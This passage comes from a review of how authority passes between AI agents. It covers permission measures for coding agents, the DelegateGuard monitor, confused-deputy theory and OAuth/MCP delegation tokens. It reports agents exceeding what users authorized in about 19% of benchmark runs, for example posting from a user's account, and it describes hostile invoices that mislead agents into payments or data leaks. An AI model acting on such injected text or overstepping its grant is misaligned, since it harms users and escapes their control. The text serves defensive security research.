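| Reviewer must approve | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For the real agents, Chen and colleagues listed 599 outcomes, from reading private files to deploying software. In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, the assistant can achieve 318 of them alone and another 279 with the user's approval. Nobody can achieve the remaining two. The assistant's score is therefore:

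a(assistant) = (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 457.5 / 599 = 0.764

The user gets half a point for each of the 279 shared outcomes, so the user's score is 139.5 / 599 = 0.233. System Authority is 597 / 599 = 0.997, and Authority Separation is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 1.467.

### What the settings changed

Chen and colleagues examined 13 configurations by reading the source code and running the operations in controlled environments. The table shows ten of them. Codex's Auto mode has a reviewing model give approval instead of the user, and Gemini's Model Review adds such a model to its existing modes.

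| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | One principal is enough | Two needed | Three needed | m̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask and Auto | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build and Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Gemini Default with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
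| Gemini Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |

Switching Codex from Ask mode to Full Access adds only two outcomes to those it can bring about, but it raises the share it can achieve alone from 53% to 100%. If a hostile document misled the assistant, the attacker would still need the user's approval for 279 outcomes in Ask mode, but for none in Full Access.

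OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from using the ordinary file-editing tool, but it removes none of the outcomes available in Build mode, because the agent can still run shell commands and delegate work to other agents. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of achievable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. The two products use the same name for very different limits, and users cannot tell this from the menu.

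These results arise because, under this method, a restriction makes an outcome impossible only if it blocks every way to produce it, and an approval rule adds a necessary participant only if no smaller coalition can bypass the rule. For example, Codex asks for approval of some deletion commands, but the assistant can delete files inside the project folder by other means. Outside that folder, a sandbox limits what any command can reach, so in Ask mode the assistant still cannot delete files without the user.

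A reviewer can also add authority of its own. The reviewing model in Codex's Auto mode has a "read-only" profile, yet it can achieve 134 outcomes alone. Most involve reading, but 27 change something outside ordinary files. For example, the model can roll back an open database transaction through an existing connection. Its score is (134 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.457, compared with 0.233 for the user it replaces.

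### Copying authority and dividing it

Adding an agent does not necessarily add a check. A sub-agent that Codex's assistant creates in Ask mode inherits the assistant's permissions and approval rules. Both agents score 0.764, because each can achieve the 318 outcomes alone and the other 279 with the user. Chen and colleagues call this replication. They use the term separation for cases where the new participant becomes necessary to an outcome, as the reviewer does in the bank.

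By design, the scores don't have to add up to one. If two clerks can each empty the same safe alone, the formula gives each a score of 1, because 1/2 would suggest that the second clerk had made the first less dangerous. Adding a reviewing model to Gemini's Yolo mode does lower the assistant's score, from 0.916 to 0.468, because the assistant now needs the reviewer for nearly everything.

An agent's name does not reliably show what it copies. OpenCode's Explore sub-agent is meant to explore code, but it scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. In Gemini, the Investigator scores 0.115 without Model Review, and the CLI Help agent scores zero.

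A hostile message is less likely to cause a payment if two particular agents must agree to it than if any one of several can make it alone. Suppose the message misleads any given agent 2% of the time, independently of the others. If ten agents can each make a payment alone and all ten read the message, the chance that at least one pays is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If a payment needs two particular agents to agree, the chance is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. The second figure is probably too low, because the same message may well mislead two agents built on the same model.

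### The limits of AuthorityLens

All three measures depend on the list of outcomes and weight every outcome equally, so choosing a colour in the terminal counts as much as deploying software. A change from 597 to 599 is small, but one of the two extra outcomes is changing a password, which some companies would care about more than a hundred others. The list suits coding agents, so a company that wants to know who can pay its invoices would have to write its own, and the result would depend on which payments it thought to include.

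Some effects are hard to list in advance. Surapani and colleagues point out that an assistant with access to a calendar, location data, email and contacts may infer relationships that no single source discloses. The assistant is allowed to read each source, but the combination may reveal something the user has no right to know.

The measures also describe what is possible without estimating how often it happens. An assistant that can bring about an outcome alone in one rare state gets the maximum score for that outcome. An obedient assistant and a hostile one get the same score. A reviewer who approves everything counts as much as a careful one, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people accept most permission prompts. The Authority Separation figures therefore show how many principals have to take part, but requiring more principals is useful protection only if the extra ones sometimes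 refuse.

If the researchers' search missed a route, true System Authority can only be higher than they report, and the number of principals needed for an outcome can only be lower. An individual principal's reported score could be too high or too low.

Finally, AuthorityLens measures effective authority regardless of what anyone wanted the agent to do. Codex in Full Access mode gets the same scores whether the user asked for a plan or a complete overhaul of the project. Calculating excess authority therefore requires a separate statement of what the user granted.

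### Whether agents stay within the grant

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 286 tasks a contract with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions that go beyond what the user authorized. In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts a reply from the user's account, which the user never authorized.

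The test environment deliberately leaves the forbidden actions unblocked, so every agent has the effective authority to overstep, but the tasks can be completed without doing so. Across 6,864 runs with four models in three harnesses, agents exceeded the authority the user had granted in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. Overall, it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

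A test that looks only for damage would miss many of these actions. An agent asked to suggest emails for deletion might delete a few advertisements itself, and the user would lose nothing of value. In matched tasks, agents overstepped in 20.8% of runs when the action caused no direct harm and in 17.9% when it did. They also overstepped more under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%), so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would leave much of this behaviour in place.

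The 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had already exceeded its instructions, which probably raises the rate. But they counted only the forbidden actions named in each contract, so an agent that overstepped in some other way would have passed.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking gives the user a chance to refuse, and the simulated user in these tests always refused actions outside the contract. But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often in tasks where the boundary was easy to see.

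## Delegation: how authority should pass from one agent to the next

In delegation, one principal gives another a task and some authority to perform it. An agent that keeps to its own task can still do harm by delegating part of it with too many rights. Researchers largely agree on the basic rule, attenuation, under which authority can shrink at a handover but never grow. They disagree about what a system must check to enforce it.

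### The rule and its proof

Write Cᵢ for the set of rights that a request carries at step i, where each right is an operation on a particular resource. C₀ is the set that the user granted at the start. Attenuation requires, at every handover:

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

The proof that this works takes two lines:

1. Applying the rule at each handover gives Cₙ ⊆ Cₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ C₀.
2. Any right in Cₙ is therefore also in C₀, so the last step holds nothing that the origin lacked.

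If C₀ contains only the rights to read the inbox and reply to the user, a right to pay can't appear at any later step. *Proof-of-Continuity* points out that a right an agent drops can't come back either. A sub-agent that turns out to need a second folder has to ask someone who still holds the right to it.

The proof covers only rights that agents pass along with the request. In the invoice example, the finance sub-agent had its own payment credential from the operator. The orchestrator never passed on a right to pay, so the rule arguably held at every handover, but the attacker still got the money. A working system must also stop agents from using rights they got elsewhere to serve a request.

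### DelegateGuard's grants and checks

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a reference monitor, a program outside the language model that checks every proposed action and can refuse it. Each agent works under a grant with seven parts:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

- h is the holder, the agent that may use the grant.
- p is the purpose, written like a folder path, so that "summarise/format" lies inside "summarise".
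- L is the set of labels on the data that the holder may handle, such as "confidential contract".
- O is the set of operations it may perform.
- S is the set of sinks, the places to which it may send or write data.
- d is the delegation depth, which limits how many further handovers can follow.
- r records whether someone has revoked the grant.

When an agent proposes an action, the monitor allows it only if all of these are true:

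1. The agent is the grant's holder.
2. The action's purpose lies within p.
3. The operation is in O.
4. Every label on the data is in L.
5. The destination is in S.
6. Nobody has revoked this grant or any grant it came from.

A handover creates a child grant from a parent grant. The monitor allows it only if the parent is active and has a depth above zero. The child's depth must be smaller than the parent's, its purpose must lie within the parent's, and its labels, operations and sinks must be subsets of the parent's.

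A trusted program called the adapter issues the first grant, using a template for each kind of task. The software that connects to a mailbox or a code repository attaches the labels. The language model does neither job, because it may have read hostile text.

### The invoice example as sets

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox. The orchestrator wants to delegate the summary's layout to a formatting agent. A hostile email then leads the orchestrator to request a second delegation, to the finance sub-agent.

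| Part of the grant | Orchestrator | Formatting agent | Finance sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | summarise | summarise/format | pay |
| Labels | {invoice text} | {invoice text} | {invoice text} |
| Operations | {read, transform, transmit, delegate} | {transform, transmit} | {pay} |
| Sinks | {internal workspace, reply to user} | {reply to user} | {bank} |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor's decision | First grant, from the adapter | Permitted | Refused |

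The formatting agent's grant fits inside the orchestrator's on every row. The finance grant exceeds it on the purpose, operations and sinks rows, so the monitor refuses it before the finance sub-agent sees any message. The orchestrator could pass the purpose check by describing the payment as "summarise/pay", but its own grant would still lack the operation and the sink. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this kind of relabelling, and the monitor blocked it every time.

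All this helps only if the finance sub-agent can't pay another way. Either its standing credential must be removed, or the payment tool must accept only calls the monitor has approved. Tran-Truong and colleagues require every tool call, message, memory write and new agent to pass through the monitor. They also require a network rule that stops agents from opening their own connections.

Revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it. If the user cancels the summary, the monitor marks the orchestrator's grant and all its descendants as revoked. If the formatting agent is still waiting in a queue and starts work an hour later, the monitor blocks its first action. Nobody has to find and cancel that agent's grant separately, which is the kind of task Cline's staff got wrong when they deleted the wrong token.

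### Tests with misled models

The researchers built 45 attacks by combining five office workflows, three routes for hostile text (tool output, shared memory and messages between agents) and three aims (sending data outside, widening a grant and acting after a cancellation). Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44, but DelegateGuard blocked every one.

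Any correct version of the monitor would block these attacks, since each one requires something that the grant excludes. The figures of 42 and 44 are more informative, because they show that these two models' own judgement gave almost no protection. Newer models resist much better, but the monitor's decision doesn't depend on which model made the proposal.

In a second study, Qwen2.5-7B agents exchanged messages over several turns and could revise a plan after a refusal. Half of the 90 runs contained an attack. Without the monitor, 38 of those 45 runs leaked data (84.4%). With it, nine did (20%), and the agents completed all 45 harmless runs. In one email task, the model tried again to send data to the same outside address right after the monitor refused.

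The leaks all came from the code-review workflow, which leaked in all nine of its attacked runs. The other four workflows had no leaks, so the rate of 0.20 is an average of one workflow that always leaked under attack and four that never did.

A much simpler control stops about as many leaks. In another test, Tran-Truong and colleagues wrote 26 attacks, most of which stay within the authority the agent already has. They then added ten cases that a list of permitted destinations can't express.

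| Control | Leaks in 26 attacks | Harmless tasks blocked, of 5 | Actions allowed after cancellation, of 5 | Wrong data sent to a permitted sink, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Fixed list of permitted sinks | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter that blocks any message containing the secret | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that worries only about data going to strangers could get most of the benefit from the list. The grants matter when a task has ended or when the right tool receives the wrong data. But the researchers picked those ten cases to illustrate the difference, so the last two columns don't show how often it would matter in an office.

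### Sinks that outsiders can read

In the code-review workflow, the agent's job is to post a comment in a repository that outsiders can read. An attacker would look in that same comment for details of an unpublished security flaw.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this type can close the gap. Their Proposition 1 covers any monitor that decides by holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and the chain of grants, without checking the message's content or length. If such a monitor allows a harmless comment, it must also allow a second comment that matches the first on all six but contains a secret, because it has the same information in both cases. Anyone watching the repository can then read the secret.

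The proposition's claim about "arbitrary secret content" holds only if the labels are the same in both cases. If trusted software attaches the labels and they stay with the data, a forbidden label on a secret would give the monitor a reason to refuse. Labels didn't help in the attacks on code review, because the task itself permitted the label on the flaw and the test also let a compromised agent leave the label off.

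The gap also appears outside code review. In three other workflows with publicly visible sinks, 36 of 84 attacks leaked data. When every legitimate sink was treated as internal, no attacks leaked data.

A payment has the same weakness, because the payee can usually read the reference line. A hostile invoice might include an instruction to put a customer's details there, and the finance sub-agent's grant to pay that supplier would allow it. Restricting the line to an eight-digit invoice number would leave little room for a leak, but this falls outside the proposition because it depends on the message's content and length. If the message is free text, a person or program has to read it, and in these tests the filter that did this also blocked four of the five harmless tasks.

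### Whether a valid token is enough

Suppose one finance agent serves two people. One, a manager, asks it to pay a bill, and the agent receives a token for payments. The other, an assistant, asks it to summarize some invoices, one of which contains a hostile request to pay. The agent acts on both payment requests, using the same token. A payment service that checks only the token and the operation has to treat the two payments alike, although it should accept the manager's and refuse the one requested in the invoice.

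*Proof-of-Continuity* states this as a theorem. Let A(o, r, ℓ) be the decision on operation o and resource r, where ℓ is the lineage, the chain of steps that led to the request. If A ignores ℓ, then A(o, r, ℓ) = A(o, r, ℓ′) for any two lineages, so it can't accept one payment and refuse the other. Any check that distinguishes the two payments must use some information about the lineage. Tying the token to one agent's secret key doesn't help, because that proves who presents the token but not which request led to its use. Karp, a capability researcher, argued similarly in August 2025 that the verifier receives a legitimate request from Bob and has no way to check that Bob made it because Alice asked.

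The paper's remedy is proof of continuity. Each step must include evidence that it continues the previous step, and its rights must be a subset of the previous step's rights. The finance agent may hold both people's rights at once, but it may use only those that came with the request it is serving.

DelegateGuard doesn't fully meet this standard. It checks the chain behind the grant, but if the same agent holds live grants from two requests, the agent chooses which one to use. A hostile invoice in the assistant's task could lead the agent to pay under the manager's grant, and all six conditions could still be true. The monitor records which channel influenced an action, but only for the log.

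The theorem is less damaging to existing tokens than it sounds, because it defines a possession-based check as one that ignores lineage. If a token is valid for only one request and the service checks this, it already counts as continuity under the paper's terms. The argument identifies information that a check needs, but does not establish how much of it a well-designed token could carry.

Producing the evidence is harder. The paper assumes that unforgeable proof of each link exists and leaves its construction to others. It also lets a program start a new chain for its own housekeeping, as Hardy's compiler did when it wrote usage statistics. A misled agent could present a payment as housekeeping without any set in the assistant's chain growing. Gallo, the paper's author, lists this as future work. It may be the main difficulty for a language model, because the request and the hostile invoice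 are in the same block of text and nobody can reliably tell which caused the payment.

### Naming a target and holding the right to it

Capability researchers blame an earlier design choice, the separation of a target's name from the right to use it. In Miller and Shapiro's comparison, cp needs all of the user's file rights because it receives only names, while cat needs only two files that the command shell has already opened. Hardy's compiler could safely have kept its access to the statistics file if it had received its output file already open, as cat does, because the user had no right to open the billing records and so could not have passed them as the output file.

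In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use the phrase "no designation without authority" to mean that a reference to a resource always carries the right to use it. They contrast this with a looser picture in which a capability is like a key. A person with a ring of keys chooses the door and the key separately, so a stranger can pick the door while the holder supplies the key. An object capability is a single reference that both identifies the target and grants access to it.

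Much of the dispute comes from the difference between a key, which is separate from the name of the resource it opens, and a capability, which joins the name and the right to use it. An agent that sends an access token along with an account name is using a key, so Gallo's objection applies. Gallo accepts that joining the name and the right prevents the classic confused deputy problem at a single step, and claims only that the protection can fail when a program keeps a capability and later uses it for a different request.

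Object capabilities also enforce attenuation without a monitor, because a program can pass on only the references it has. They can support revocation too. In Miller and colleagues' example, Alice lends Bob her access to Carol by giving him a forwarder, a small program that relays his messages. When Alice switches it off, Bob loses access, and so does anyone he passed it to. This method dates from 1974 and has the same effect as DelegateGuard's cascading revocation.

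In July 2026, Karp asked other specialists for a proof that a capability system can't contain a confused deputy (Karp 2026, *Confused deputy*). William Leslie replied with a counterexample in which a deputy keeps its capabilities in a table and lets the client pick one. Mark Miller said the claim holds if the deputy identifies its targets only by capabilities, but he called this "such a severe restriction" that many normal programs would not meet it. He thought most of those programs would be safe anyway, though that argument would not prove it.

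An agent with a list of tools closely resembles Leslie's counterexample. It holds its capabilities in a table and picks one based on text. Giving each tool a perfect object capability would change little if an email can still lead the model to choose the payment tool. To prevent this, the right to pay would have to come with the user's request, just as the command shell passes open files to cat.

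### What Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, tested the capability claim in a small programming language. Every memory location has an owner, and code may write to a location only if the code ranks at least as high as the owner. The access-control version checks each write, while the capability version stops code from even obtaining a reference to a location it may not write to.

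They call a program free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, either the attacker can't influence what ends up there or the attacker could have written the same value directly. Capabilities meet this definition in the compiler example but fail in other cases, which have close equivalents in the invoice example.

| What the attacker controls | Example in the language | Equivalent for invoices | Do capabilities stop it? |
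|---|---|---|---|
| The target | The compiler's output file | The account that receives the money | Yes, if the requester has to supply the reference |
| The value | A deputy copies the attacker's number to a protected location | The amount on a real supplier's bill | No |
| A condition | A deputy writes 41 or 42, depending on the attacker's setting | Whether a bill appears to be due | No |

In the last two rows, the deputy already has the right to write to the target and the attacker never names it. Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent every attack if neither the deputy's code nor the starting memory contains a reference to any such target. But a deputy like that has no sensitive rights of its own, and a finance agent needs those rights to be useful. The researchers similarly say that the restrictions make their language "useless for almost all practical purposes".

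They also prove that full provenance tracking prevents every attack without these restrictions. The system marks each value with a lower bound on the rank of everything that influenced it, including through conditions, and blocks writes of low-ranked values to high-ranked locations. This takes more computing time and also stops some harmless programs. Programmers can exempt code that is meant to accept outside influence, such as code that charges users by the size of the file they compile.

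Whether this refutes the capability researchers depends on the definition of a confused deputy. Karp says a confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource that somebody else designated, so by his definition the second and third rows show a different kind of fault. Specialists haven't settled the question, and they exchanged 26 messages about the paper on the cap-talk mailing list in the autumn of 2026. The definition matters little to a company that pays a real supplier 9,000 euros instead of 900. Proof of continuity wouldn't stop that payment either, unless the original grant limited the amount.

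### Services with different vocabularies

The subset rule assumes that every service describes rights in the same terms. *ZTAuth* (Karp, 2025) gives a case where they don't. Alice asks Bob's backup service to "backup in out", where "in" and "out" are two files. Bob's service then asks Carol's copying service to "copy in out". Alice's request never included a right called "copy", so a strict check would refuse an ordinary backup. Someone told Karp that calling another service doesn't add authority, but Karp worried that exempting such calls from the check could reintroduce the confused deputy problem.

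When services describe rights in different terms, *Proof-of-Continuity* uses a translation T from one service's terms to the next, so the rule becomes Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ T(Cᵢ). The two-line proof then shows only that the last step holds nothing beyond the translated rights of the origin. It also assumes that removing rights from a set never adds rights to its translation. Translating "backup" into "copy these two files" is safe, but translating it into "copy anything" is not. The paper takes the translations as given and doesn't say how to write or check them.

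Capabilities deal with Karp's case more neatly. Bob's service has its own reference to Carol's service and passes on Alice's references to the two files. Alice never needs a right to copy, and Carol's service can touch only the files that Alice supplied. But this works only if every service accepts references. A bank that accepts account numbers instead of references needs a component that turns an approved bill into an account number. Zheng and Yang's faulty adapter inserted the attacker's account at that step.

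### Requests that merge

An agent may also combine work from two users in one step. Gallo models only a single line of steps and leaves merging to future work. The two obvious ways to extend the model both fail. Suppose Alice grants a right to query a database and Carol grants a right to update it. If the merged step gets only the rights that both users granted, it has none and can't do anything. If it gets every right that either user granted, hostile text in Alice's material can make the agent use Carol's right to update the database, which is the confused deputy problem again.

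Keeping the two grants apart is better, with every operation specifying which one it uses. Capabilities make this possible, since a program can receive one reference for the query and another for the update, but they don't guarantee it. *Designating the resource with certificate capabilities* (Karp, 2026) describes a case in which Bob receives both rights to the same resource as signed certificates, then calls a service that queries its first argument and updates its second. In some systems he can identify each certificate only by the resource's name. Both certificates share that name, so he can't specify which right goes with which argument, and if the system matches them incorrectly, the call fails. Identifying each certificate by its own fingerprint solves the problem, which Karp calls a corner case that took months to find.

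A wrong guess in Karp's example causes only a puzzling error, but an agent that chooses the wrong grant could cause a payment. Separate references don't prevent that if the model chooses which one to use. Hardy's engineers had already tried requiring a program to specify which authority it was using. That works for a compiler, whose programmer knows in advance which authority to use, but an agent has to work out from its text which user each action serves.

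DelegateGuard separates grants more strictly, since each grant has one parent and each action uses one grant. An action that needs both Alice's data and Carol's sink would fail unless the adapter wrote a joint grant, and somebody would then have to decide whether both users had agreed to it.

### A first grant that is too broad

Neither approach prevents misuse when C₀ is too broad. If the adapter grants a right to pay anyone, the right to pay the attacker is a subset of that grant, and using it is a valid continuation of the request. An object capability for unrestricted payments would also allow the payment.

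Tran-Truong and colleagues measured the effect by leaving their monitor unchanged and introducing errors into the adapter. With a correct grant, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. Adding one outside web address to the permitted sinks, as a developer might for convenience, let 30 succeed. The other 15, which relied on a cancelled grant, still failed. Extra labels, an unneeded operation and a greater delegation depth did no harm by themselves. Some other errors, such as leaving out the right to transmit, blocked all 45 harmless tasks. A developer would notice those errors within minutes, but the extra address caused no visible failures until an attack.

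The researchers recommend that the adapter add a new external sink only after a user confirms it or a company rule allows it. That is sensible, but user confirmation brings back the problem of people approving whatever appears on the screen.

The capability style has a practical advantage here. With the cat command, for example, the user grants access by supplying the files, so the grant is no larger than the request. In the discussion of Karp's certificates, Matt Rice argued that a program should start with no rights and add each one as needed. If a certificate bundles several rights, Bob has to do extra work to pass on only some of them.

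A user who attaches three invoices and asks for a summary grants access to those three documents, while one who asks for "the invoices in my inbox" grants access to the whole inbox, because the agent has to search it to find them. Many people want an agent precisely for the second kind of request, and somebody still has to decide how much access to grant initially for those requests.

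## Credentials: how deployed systems carry delegated authority

The service at the end of the chain receives only the credential that an agent attaches to its call, however narrow the first grant is. Most web services accept either an API key, which is a secret string that identifies an account, or an OAuth access token. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to another without sharing a password. It is older than AI agents, and its tokens omit much of the information a service would need to refuse the invoice payment.

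### What the payment service receives

An agent's call to a payment service contains the operation, its details (such as the account and the amount) and the token. Many tokens are signed records with fields like these:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's login server |
| Audience | The payment service |
| Subject | The accountant for whom the agent acts |
| Client | The invoice assistant |
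| Scope | Make payments |
| Expiry | 10:30 today |

The service checks the token's signature, audience, scope and expiry, and pays if all four are valid. Scopes are usually broad labels, so this token would allow a payment of any amount to any payee. The token has no field for the user's actual request or for the email that prompted the call.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Newer methods such as DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) also require the caller to prove that it has a secret key. This stops a thief who has copied only the token, but it doesn't stop an agent from being misled into misusing its own token.

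### How an agent gets its token

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps for agents that connect to tools over the web:

1. The client, which is the part of the host that talks to one server, calls that server without a token.
2. The server refuses and points the client to an authorization server, which issues tokens. It should also list the scopes that the client needs.
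3. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server and names the server it wants to use.
4. The user logs in and approves. The authorization server sends a one-time code back through the browser.
5. The client trades the code for an access token. It must also supply a secret whose fingerprint it sent in step 3, so a stolen code is useless by itself.
6. The client attaches the token to every call, and the server checks that it is the token's intended recipient.

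The user takes part only in step 4, when the agent may not have read any invoices. The user's approval covers a type of operation, such as making payments, and applies to later calls whose details nobody knows yet.

An agent's scopes can also build up. If an agent tries something its token doesn't cover, the client should request a new token with all the scopes it asked for before plus the missing ones:

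new scopes = old scopes ∪ missing scopes

This keeps the agent from losing access it still needs. But an assistant that has read invoices for months and then makes one approved payment will afterwards hold both the right to read invoices and the right to make payments, and the specification describes no step for giving up the payment right.

### Token exchange and the invoice chain

A sub-agent usually has no user present to approve anything. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can instead trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it in 2020.

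The program sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the user it is working for. It can add an actor token, which identifies the program that will act. The server then issues a new token for either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, the new token names only the user, so the next service can't tell the program from the user. Under delegation, the token names both, and each further exchange can nest the earlier actors inside the latest one, so that the token lists the whole chain. The user's token can also specify who may act for them, so the authorization server can refuse anyone else.

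Suppose one company runs all the agents, and every agent uses token exchange with delegation. The accountant, whose job includes paying bills, asks for a summary of the invoices.

| Handover | Programs named in the token | Scope | Missing from the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant to orchestrator | Orchestrator | Read mail | The request for a summary |
| Orchestrator to finance sub-agent | Orchestrator | Use the finance agent | The limit to reading |
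| Finance sub-agent to payment service | Finance sub-agent, and before it the orchestrator | Make payments | The email behind the call |

The read-only limit disappears at the second handover because the standard allows the new token to be narrower than the old one but doesn't require it. The authorization server applies its own policy for the next service, which correctly allows an accountant to use the finance agent. A stricter server that refused any scope missing from the incoming token would also block many legitimate handovers, as in Karp's backup example.

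At the third handover, the payment service has a complete list of names but may base access decisions on only part of it. Jones and colleagues specify that earlier actors are "informational only" and that a service must ignore them in those decisions. A payment service would break the standard if it refused calls from any chain that included a mail-reading agent.

Many systems would lose more than this. In the original example, the finance sub-agent used the operator's own credential, so the token sent to the payment service wouldn't identify any user. A similar loss can occur behind an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server to pass on the token it received. A server that calls another company's service needs a separate token from that service's authorization server. This is sensible, because a token for a calendar shouldn't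 also give access to a bank account. But unless somebody links the two tokens, the second contains no information about the request that led to it.

### Tokens that a holder can restrict

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at every handover. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, avoid this by letting any holder add restrictions without asking the issuer. They rely on a keyed hash H, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code and that nobody can run backwards. The issuer has a secret key K and computes the first code:

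s₀ = H(K, token identifier)

An orchestrator that wants to pass on less than it has adds a restriction and computes the next code, using the old code as the key. It can then do the same again:

s₁ = H(s₀, "read only")

s₂ = H(s₁, "until 10:30")

The agent gives the sub-agent the identifier, the two restrictions and s₂, but keeps s₀ and s₁. A service that knows K can repeat the calculation and compare the result with s₂. The sub-agent can add a third restriction in the same way, but it can't remove the time limit, because that would require s₁, which it can't work out from s₂.

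This enforces attenuation simply, but to check a token, the service needs the secret key or has to query someone who has it. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to create one.

For agents, the bigger problem is that adding a restriction is voluntary. The orchestrator still has its unrestricted macaroon, and an email that can mislead it into delegating a payment can also mislead it into passing that macaroon on unchanged. Either the harness has to add the restriction, or the orchestrator's macaroon has to be limited from the start.

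*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) takes the choice away from the agent. Its tokens resemble macaroons, but a central program called a broker issues a new one at each handover. The new token can't grant more authority than the old one, it expires quickly, and only the receiving agent can use it. This gives up the main convenience of macaroons, since every handover again needs a call to the issuer.

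### Where the standards stand

Authorization is optional in MCP, and a server that runs on the user's own machine should take its credentials from the local settings instead. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 study in which Zhou and colleagues examined 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. More than 40% offered tools without any authentication, and all 119 OAuth-enabled servers they tested had at least one flaw.

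The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) acknowledge that its design assumes "a person with a browser at consent time", but callers are increasingly agents whose user is absent or sub-agents that should have less access than their parent. Existing servers make do with API keys that people paste in and long-lived refresh tokens, which a client uses to get new access tokens. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026) made agent identity a priority. It plans to standardize how agents connect under their own identity or a user's, and to finish DPoP, which was already under review when the maintainers wrote the *2026 MCP Roadmap*.

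One extension for companies is already stable, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. It lets an organisation connect its staff to MCP servers through its central login system, so employees don't have to approve each server. This removes many approval prompts, but the token then reflects the employer's decision that staff may use a tool and no longer shows that the individual employee agreed.

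The A2A protocol, through which agents hand tasks to each other, specifies less about authorization. Its 2025 documentation had agents obtain credentials outside the protocol and send them with each request. Version 1.0 added a state in which an agent pauses mid-task to ask for authorization. Agents pass the request up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the specification deliberately doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. AGNTCY promotes its own identity system as a way to fill this gap, but the gap is real. Two products could both comply with A2A even if one treats a "yes" as approval for a single payment and the other treats it as approval for the rest of the day.

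Several drafts submitted to the IETF propose ways to record delegation chains. They are individual drafts, which anyone may submit, and the IETF hasn't adopted them as standards.

- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, object that token exchange can list earlier actors but has no common rules for preserving or checking the list. They propose six variants, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose.
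- The *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* separates three identities that current systems often mix up: the registered software, the person who authorized it, and the agent now using that authorization.
- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance*, adds a signed receipt for each handover, so that a later reader can tell which issuer added which name.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), from the American standards agency NIST, sets out the general principle that a program earns no trust from its place on the network and that the system evaluates each access explicitly. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) builds on it. The NIST document predates today's agents and has no format for a delegation chain.

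### Eight requirements and nine standards

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker fully controls what the model writes. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra rights, and a compromised sub-agent with too much access. They derive eight requirements from these threats and compare nine standards against the requirements by reading the specifications. The table shows five of the nine. SPIFFE gives each running program its own cryptographic identity.

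| Requirement | OAuth 2.1 | Token exchange | SPIFFE | Macaroons | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Rights only shrink at a handover | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Token works only for its holder | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Short lifetime | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Automatic replacement of keys | No | No | Yes | No | No |
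| Withdrawal reaches every service | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Complete audit record | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Decisions made outside the model | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |

No standard meets all eight requirements, and the researchers found no standard profile that combines narrowing, binding to the holder, short lifetimes and outside enforcement at every handover. Some of the marks are generous. Macaroons get full credit for tracing authority to a person, though the basic design doesn't record who added a restriction. MCP gets full credit for short lifetimes, which its specification only recommends. The paper's marks for MCP are also inconsistent. A second table shows MCP partly meeting the requirements on keys and withdrawal and failing the one on audit, the reverse of the marks here.

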